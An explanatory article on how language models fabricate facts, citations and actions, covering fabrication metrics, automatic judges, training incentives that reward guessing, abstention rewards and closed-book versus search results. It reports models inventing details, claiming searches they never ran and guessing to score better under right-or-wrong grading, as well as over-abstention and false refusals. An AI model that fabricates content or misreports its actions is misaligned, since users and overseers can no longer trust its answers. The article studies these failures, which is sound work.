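# How retrieval, citations and tools change the fabrication seen in language models

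## What counts as fabrication and how it is counted

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, give fluent and often correct answers, but some answers contain invented people, dates, court cases or journal articles. Much of the research literature calls this hallucination. A plainer name is fabrication, which means content that a model presents as fact, as a source or as a completed action without support from its knowledge, its documents or the results of its tools. Developers connect chatbots to search engines, document collections and other tools partly to reduce fabrication, and they publish percentages to show by how much, but those percentages depend heavily on what the developer counted.

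Suppose someone asks a chatbot who designed the clock tower in Harrowmere, a fictional town, and when it was finished. Working from memory, the chatbot replies "Edith Crane, 1887". A reader can't tell from the reply whether the name and year come from something in the training text or are the sort of name and year that answers to such questions tend to contain.

Suppose the chatbot now has a search engine and finds a town council page, which records that the mayor laid the foundation stone in 1887 but doesn't mention an architect. The chatbot again replies "Edith Crane, 1887". The year is now a misreading of a real page, and the name is an addition that the page doesn't support. The chatbot could also claim to have searched when it hadn't, in which case it would have invented an action.

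Finally, the user asks for a source, and the chatbot cites a 1974 booklet on the tower's history. If the booklet doesn't exist, or the citation gets its details wrong, that is a reference failure. If the booklet is real but never mentions Edith Crane, that is a content-grounding failure, and a reader who only looks up the title will miss it.

The reply from memory drew on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its weights, the numbers set during training. Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question and placing their text in the model's input. Grounding means tying each claim in an answer to a source that supports it. Retrieval can succeed while grounding fails, as happened with the council page. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, which would have been the right reply without any information about Harrowmere.

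Researchers test models with tools disabled, which many papers call closed-book, and with tools enabled. A closed-book model answers from memory alone, while a model with tools may search, read documents or run code. A count in either condition gives observed fabrication, the part that a particular test or user detects in a particular setup. A good search result can reduce observed fabrication without changing the model's inclination to guess, which is a trained tendency to give a specific answer when it lacks the knowledge.

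### Errors that involve no invention

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Late in 2024, a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. Paris had held the Games by then, so the answer is false, but it is outdated rather than fabricated because it agrees with everything the model had access to. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also separates fabrication from reasoning errors, such as writing 1 + 1 = 3, and from searches that return irrelevant documents. A model that accurately repeats a wrong date from a web page hasn't fabricated anything either, since the mistake was already in the page.

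These distinctions depend on a standard for judging the answer, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Bang and colleagues use the information the model had access to, meaning its training data and the text in its input. In another of their examples, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and asks what the document says. The reply "Paris" is true but still counts as hallucination because it contradicts the document. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, follow an older split between factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with instructions and context). They count the failures of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools) as failures of faithfulness, for example when an agent invents a tool parameter or distorts a tool result. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in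 *FActScore*, use a narrower standard, which is whether a source that readers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, supports the claim. They chose it because sources sometimes conflict, so a single global truth is often unavailable.

Comparing an answer with the model's training data comes closest to testing for invention, but outsiders can rarely inspect that data. Bang and colleagues get around this by writing questions from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a claim somewhere else, so a mismatch with one article does not prove a mismatch with the training data. Truth is easier to check, because anyone can search the web. But a truth test counts the outdated Olympics answer and the faithfully copied mistake as failures, and it counts a lucky guess as a success. If Edith Crane really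 had designed the tower, a model that named her without any information about it would have passed the test with a fabricated answer. The rates that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT conversations rest on web checks of this kind, so they measure error, which only partly overlaps with fabrication.

### The main rates

For long answers there are two common measures.

Claim-level rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims checked

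Response-level rate = responses with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all responses

In a hypothetical set of ten answers about local history, each containing 20 checkable claims, eight of the 200 claims are unsupported. The claim-level rate is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. The response-level rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, if those eight claims are in eight different answers, but only 10% if they are all in one. The claim-level rate matters more to someone who wants a single date from one of these answers, and the response-level rate to someone who plans to forward a whole answer to a client.

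OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* also warns that claim-level rates run far below response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. The two rates may also count different errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the claim-level rate as the percentage of factual claims with minor or major errors, and the response-level rate as the percentage of responses with at least one major error. OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for gpt-5-thinking, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3.

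The two error rates for gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, look too close together. The chart gives 7.2 correct claims per response, so a response holds about 7.5 claims in all. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, roughly 29% of responses would contain an error (1 − 0.955^7.5). Errors may cluster in a few responses, which would lower that number. But the response-level rate also leaves out minor errors, so 4.8% is not the share of responses with any mistake.

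Relative figures need similar care. OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort and with search on. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the settings may differ and 30% of a small rate is a small number of percentage points.

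Short factual questions allow a simpler count. Each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, and the three shares add up to 100%.

Correct share = correct replies ÷ all questions

Wrong share = wrong replies ÷ all questions

Abstained share = abstentions ÷ all questions

Many papers add a fourth figure, the share of wrong replies among the questions that the model attempted.

Wrong when attempted = wrong ÷ (correct + wrong)

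Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia and had 13 models answer them without search. The table shows four of the models. They date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct | Wrong when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
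| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 24.4% | 19.0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 45.2% |

No single column shows which of these models fabricates least. The small Llama model gave the fewest wrong answers because it rarely answered, and when it did, it was wrong nearly half the time. The large Llama model was wrong least often when it attempted an answer. GPT-4o had the largest share of wrong answers of the four, but it also got the most right.

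Accuracy alone is the worst of these measures because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini without web access answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer model abstained on about half of the questions and the older one on about 1%.

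Abstaining can also be a mistake. Bang and colleagues call an abstention a false refusal when the answer was in Wikipedia. In a separate test, they ask about invented animals, products and shops, and count giving any specific details as a failure. Anyone who combines correct, wrong and abstained replies into one score has to decide how much an abstention is worth. Qiu and colleagues, who test whether models can detect fabrication, give one point for a correct verdict, half a point for "uncertain" and none for a wrong verdict.

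The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then measured the response-level error rate and how often the new model repeated the flagged error. OpenAI expects the absolute rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how likely a user's next answer is to contain an error.

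### How automatic judges check an answer

Checking long answers by hand is slow. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check each machine-written biography, which contained 26 to 41 separate facts on average. This made a thorough comparison of many models impractical, so they built an automatic version of the check.

Their method, FActScore, starts by splitting an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, names the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. In the second step a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, places them before the claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The score of one answer is

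FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

and the score of a model is the average over the answers in which it did not abstain. One minus the score is a claim-level rate, averaged answer by answer. Human checkers gave the ChatGPT of early 2023 a score of 58.3%.

The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but contested history or medicine would not. Equal weighting means that a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. Because the score ignores abstentions and missing facts, a model can raise it by writing less. Later evaluations therefore added a measure of recall, which divides the number of supported claims by a target number (32 in the version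 that Bang and colleagues use).

An automatic judge can get the average share of supported claims right while mislabelling many single claims, if its false alarms and misses cancel out. Human checkers found that, on average, 42.5% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, were supported. ChatGPT, judging the same biographies from memory, put the figure at 82.1%, so a judge without documents was close to useless. The best combination of retrieval and a second statistical check came within 1.4 percentage points of the human figure, but labels assigned at random would have produced 50%, only 7.5 points off. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT with retrieved passages judged single claims better than a smaller model did, yet its average could be further from the true one because most of its mistakes were unsupported claims labelled as supported.

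SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, was introduced with a later benchmark called LongFact and checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model first extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, it writes five search queries in turn, using the results so far to write the next one, and then decides whether the results support the claim. The model sees only snippets, the few lines that a search page shows under each link, and not the full text.

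Snippets cause errors in both directions. If the only record that the Harrowmere clock tower was finished in 1891 is a footnote deep in a long page, and no snippet shows it, the judge marks a true claim as unsupported. If a snippet reads "Harrowmere clock tower, 1887", the judge may accept the false claim that the tower was finished that year, when the full page says that the foundation stone was laid in 1887. Fan and colleagues compared judges with two human annotators on a little over 120 claims from answers to research questions. On whether the source supported the content, SAFE agreed with the humans' consensus 81.8% of the time, and a judge that opens full pages and PDFs agreed 87.9% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the claims themselves. The sample is small and covers one field.

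Judges are more accurate on short answers. Bang and colleagues report that theirs was 95.6% accurate in deciding whether a short reply was correct. For open conversations, OpenAI found that its web-connected grader and human reviewers agreed on 75% of claims. Its staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was testing its own models. The 25% disagreement rate is also far larger than the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reports for gpt-5-thinking. The difference between two models' error rates under the same judge is probably more reliable than either absolute rate, as long as the judge does not favour one model's style.

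Qiu and colleagues tested detection by planting errors in correct texts and in records of agents at work, then asking 14 models whether each item contained an error. On altered factual texts, the best model scored about 84% and most scored between 50% and 70%. Answering "uncertain" every time would score 50%. On the agents' records, the best scores were 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Web search helped only partly. Planted errors may differ from those models make unprompted, but if the result carries over, we should trust automatic counts of invented actions even less than those of invented facts.

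## Why training leaves a model inclined to guess

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage can make it more inclined to guess. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of example answers) and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

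The best-known account of why training leaves a model inclined to guess is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The account combines a theorem about pretraining with an argument about how developers grade models afterwards.

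### Pretraining on text without errors

False statements in the training text cause some false answers. But Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should still produce some even if its training text contains no errors. They show this by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of recognising them.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. Now build a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1 ÷ (number of errors), count the model's verdict as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is then

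Error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, explained below.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible mistakes on the test. When the model accepts a false statement, it assigns that statement a probability above the threshold of 1 ÷ (number of errors), while the statement's weight in the test is only half the threshold. The model therefore writes such statements at least twice as often as they count as mistakes in the test. When the model rejects a true statement, it assigns that statement too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability goes to false statements that also fall below the threshold.

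Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong (ignoring leap years). With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. The theorem gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

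Real training text covers some birthdays many times and others never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, but their share is used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, and the errors come from those.

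The exact version of this bound is the share of facts seen once minus three corrections: 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question), (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for a training set of N examples, and δ. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the 20% becomes 18.0%. With 10,000 examples, the second correction is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

Several assumptions go into this:

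- Each question has one correct answer, and only one way to write it.
- The correct answer is random, so that no pattern and no other fact helps to predict it.
- The training text contains no errors.
- The questions people ask follow the same distribution as the questions in the training text.

Relaxing some of these assumptions would probably add mistakes, since the text could then contain errors or word one fact in several ways. The assumption of randomness limits where the bound applies. The bound doesn't predict errors in spelling, which follows patterns, or in the capitals of countries, which the text repeats over and over, and base models make few errors on either.

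Calibration matters most. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. δ is a weaker check at a single probability threshold. It is the difference between the share of the training text that the model rates above the threshold and the share of its own output that it rates above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model for which the two shares differ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues say the bound covers only base models, since later training can teach a model to abstain and so lose calibration. They were replying to writers who had concluded that language models will always hallucinate.

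Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound, which did not cover questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how probable individual facts are.

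Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them, cut false output by up to 40%. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies and found an effect in the same direction, but they treat the bound as a qualitative guide because the exact coefficients varied between models. Kalai and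 Vempala reviewed the paper, so this isn't a fully independent check.

Invented references fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers repeat titles on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means that counting rare facts won't predict how often a chatbot invents a reference.

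### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a base model on answers that contain facts it can't recall may teach it to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-M. They asked the model each question many times and labelled a fact "unknown" if it never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

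The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. Early in training, when they had learned few of the unknown facts, their answers to other questions suffered little. As they learned more, their wrong answers to other questions increased roughly linearly, including on questions the original model could answer. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as a fall in hallucination followed by a rise. Developers can partly control this cause, since stopping training early or leaving out unknown facts avoids most of the harm. The experiment tested only one older model, on short factual questions.

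### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues' second argument compares tests of language models to exams where a blank answer earns no points and a guess sometimes earns one. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

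The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. For a model that should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, the deduction is t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 that is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the guess with a 10% chance now earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

points on average, so the model does better to abstain. (The preprint gives the deduction for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.) The table shows the average score of a guess for other cases. Abstaining always earns 0.

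| Chance of being right | No deduction | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

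Kalai and colleagues tested a way to reduce wrong answers by running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, because some of the discarded answers were correct. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, but its average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21 when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who picks models by accuracy would therefore reject a method that a developer who penalises errors would keep.

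They also reran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, with 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers would count and that it should guess if unsure, it abstained on 1.5%, with 21.8% correct and 76.7% wrong. The extra answers were right about 9% of the time (5.8 of 61.7 points), close to the 10% chance of guessing correctly in the exam example.

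### Reinforcement learning and lost refusals

Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive to guess during training. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic graders that give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If no practice problem has "this can't be answered" as its correct answer, training never rewards a model for noticing that information is missing.

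Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They built a set of unsolvable mathematics problems, for example ones missing a necessary quantity, and compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training could cut the rate at which models declined these problems by more than 80%. When the researchers made unsolvable problems 10% of the training mix, the models regained much of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement extended to factual questions. So the drop in refusals comes at least partly from the lack of unsolvable problems in training.

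In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful assistant shouldn't answer outright, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. These models date from 2025 or before, and the many questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered suggest that a reasoning model doesn't have to behave this way.

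### Rewarding abstention instead

In 2026, researchers repeatedly tried to discourage guessing by changing the reward, for example to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. The results were mixed.

*KARL* (2026) compares the two schemes. Right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, while the three-level reward often led models to abstain on every question. In this type of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose that early on, six of eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are abstentions. The average score is −0.75, so the abstentions, which score 0, are favoured and become more common. Once all eight answers are abstentions, none scores above the average, and the model stops learning before it finds the questions it could have answered.

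Later methods adjust the reward during training to try to avoid both of these outcomes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with models that search, for which giving up takes much less work than a multi-step search. Its method bases the reward for abstaining partly on a prior estimate of how often the model can answer each question, and lowers that reward when the model abstains too often overall. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

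These experiments are the most direct evidence that the reward shapes guessing, because behaviour changed when the reward did, sometimes far too much. They also show that penalising errors isn't enough on its own. A model has to learn which questions to skip, and this requires some internal signal of which ones it is likely to answer correctly.

### Signals for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) reported such signs inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components that each tend to respond to something fairly specific. Some components became active when the text named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others when the text named one that it couldn't.

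The researchers then turned these components up and down. Turning up the "unknown" component made the chat model decline questions about people it knew, while turning up the "known" component made it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The components came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently reused a distinction from pretraining.

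Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline by default. A group of components that favours "I can't answer that" is active for questions in general, and familiar names suppress it. Michael Jordan's name suppresses these components, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declines. When the researchers activated the components that respond to known names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

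The same failure can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This could explain why fabrication is often worst for people and places that are half known, since the signal responds to a familiar name while the question is about a particular fact. However, the evidence comes from a few models and hand-picked examples, and Anthropic's researchers say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

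### Objections to the incentive account

It is unclear how much of this the grading incentives explain. In a talk with the same title as the preprint he co-wrote, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The proof about grading shows which answer earns the most points, but it doesn't show that any commercial model guesses because of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers optimise for benchmark scores whenever they choose data, methods and models. No doubt they do to some extent, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can resist that pressure. The experiments with reinforcement learning support a narrower claim, that right-or-wrong rewards during training produce guessing.

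Their own experiment raises a different difficulty. Models can't be guessing only because they assume exam rules, since telling them the real rules didn't cure it. The four models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But where a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the fix, and would have done better by never answering. They misjudged their own chances of being right, which incentives at test time can't explain. Vempala thinks post-training itself destroys calibration by treating "I don't know" as an error. That may be so, and misfiring signals of the kind Anthropic found may also contribute.

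Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty in the question also has practical limits. Users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. The right threshold depends on the subject, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Grading that sorts answers into correct, wrong and abstained also has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1887, but I'm not sure", which is often the most useful one.

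Learning more and searching better won't fully solve the problem. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Better search makes such cases rarer, but it doesn't change how guesses are graded. Suppose a model searches for the architect of the Harrowmere clock tower and finds only the council page, which doesn't name one. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing "Edith Crane" still has a small chance of earning a point, while answering "I couldn't find out" has none.

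## What tests with tools disabled reveal

Most people use a chatbot that can search, so they see a mixture of answers from memory and answers based on documents. A change in the model's inclination to guess mainly affects the answers from memory, and how much of it users notice depends on how often the model searches. Let s be the share of answers for which the model searches, f0 the fabrication rate of the answers without search, and f1 the rate of the answers with it. Then

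Observed rate = (1 − s) × f0 + s × f1

Suppose a model searches for 90% of its answers and gives the rest from memory. It fabricates something in 5% of the answers with search and 40% of those without, so the observed rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. If new training then cuts the rate without search from 40% to 10%, the observed rate falls only to 5.5%, which hides most of the improvement. The developer could have got the same observed rate by leaving the rate without search at 40% and improving search until the rate with search fell from 5% to 1.7%.

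A developer who wants to know how a model behaves without search has to switch search off and measure it, because calculating f0 from the observed rate is too sensitive to small errors in f1. If the observed rate is 5.5%, s is 90% and f1 is 5%, then f0 is 10%. But if f1 is really 4%, f0 is 19%.

Even then the result is not quite f0, because models usually choose which questions to search on, and they don't choose at random. For example, a model might be given 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. From memory, it gets 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. With search, it gets 5% of either kind wrong. The table shows what happens if it uses search on 50 of the 100.

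| Questions it searches for | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| None (closed-book test) | 21% |
| A random half | 13% |
| The hard half | 3.5% |
| The easy half | 22.5% |

The closed-book score is 21% in every case, and s is 50% in the last three. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong does far better with search than its closed-book score suggests. Search slightly lowers the score of a model that searches for the wrong things. The inclination to guess can also affect f1, because some searches, like the one for Harrowmere's architect, don't find the answer.

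### The paired tests of GPT-5

OpenAI published results with and without search when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which other companies' software uses, don't involve browsing. It therefore worked to improve the models' browsing and to reduce the errors they make when answering from memory.

For the paired tests, OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI used the older model o3 to check the claims on the web in batches of ten. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* with the results on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where browsing was on. The benchmark columns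 show the share of wrong claims first without browsing, then with it.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore | ChatGPT: wrong claims | ChatGPT: responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 1.9% | 7.8% / 2.1% | – | – |
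| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% / – | 1.3% / – | 6.9% / – | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – | 12.9% | 20.6% |

On biographies written from memory, o4-mini made far more errors than o3 (37.7% against 24.2%), but with browsing it made slightly fewer (5.1% against 5.7%). The order also flips on LongFact's questions about objects. The browsing results alone therefore don't show that o4-mini is less accurate from memory. The flips are probably not labelling errors, because swapping the two models' values in either chart would contradict OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three benchmarks in both settings.

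The charts don't show how often each model browsed, but the formula gives an upper limit on the share of claims that came from biographies written without a search. That limit is about 14% for o4-mini (5.1 ÷ 37.7) and 24% for o3, if those biographies were as inaccurate as the ones in the closed-book test. Both models must have searched for most biographies, unless they were good at choosing the ones they could write from memory.

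Browsing doesn't always lower the error rate. On LongFact's questions about concepts, o4-mini's error rate was higher with browsing than without, though the difference was less than a percentage point and may be noise. There was little for search to correct, since most of the model's answers were already right without it.

GPT-4o is older than o3 and doesn't reason step by step before answering, yet from memory it got far fewer biographical claims wrong (5.6% against 24.2%). That fits the view that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards encourages guessing, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways and the chart doesn't show whether GPT-4o wrote shorter or vaguer biographies. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations the two were almost equal, with 12.9% and 12.7% of claims wrong. Those conversations cover much more than biographies, so the smaller gap can't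 be attributed to search alone.

OpenAI's later models show a smaller gap. According to a post by soundtech2 (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, OpenAI reported wrong information in up to 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses with browsing and 10.9% without. These figures are secondhand and are percentages of responses rather than claims, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

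In the GPT-5 system card's closed-book tests, gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 much more in biographies than on SimpleQA. It made about a sixth as many errors as o3 in biographies, but on SimpleQA it got 55% right and 40% wrong, against 54% and 46% for o3. The format probably explains much of the difference. Each SimpleQA question asks for one obscure fact, and the model has to answer or decline. In a biography, the model chooses what to mention and can leave out a date it is unsure of. OpenAI may have been more successful at teaching GPT-5 to leave out doubtful details than to decline a direct question.

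SimpleQA shows almost nothing about guessing when models can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite accuracies with web search of 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so a model that scores 95% has hardly any room to improve.

### Closed-book scores in late 2026

Researchers have since built closed-book tests with cleaner questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduces SimpleQA to 1,000 filtered and partly rewritten questions, which models are meant to answer without tools. One aim was to correct the original's bias towards certain topics and question formats. Of the models available at its release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

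*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what many users want to know. Each answer has to be stable over time and appear in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training, so a wrong answer is less likely to be about something the model never had a chance to learn. But the designers kept only questions that models still found difficult, so the absolute error rates will be higher than for typical user questions.

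AA-Omniscience puts the most weight on abstention. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The revised version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) and a hallucination rate, which it defines as

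Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

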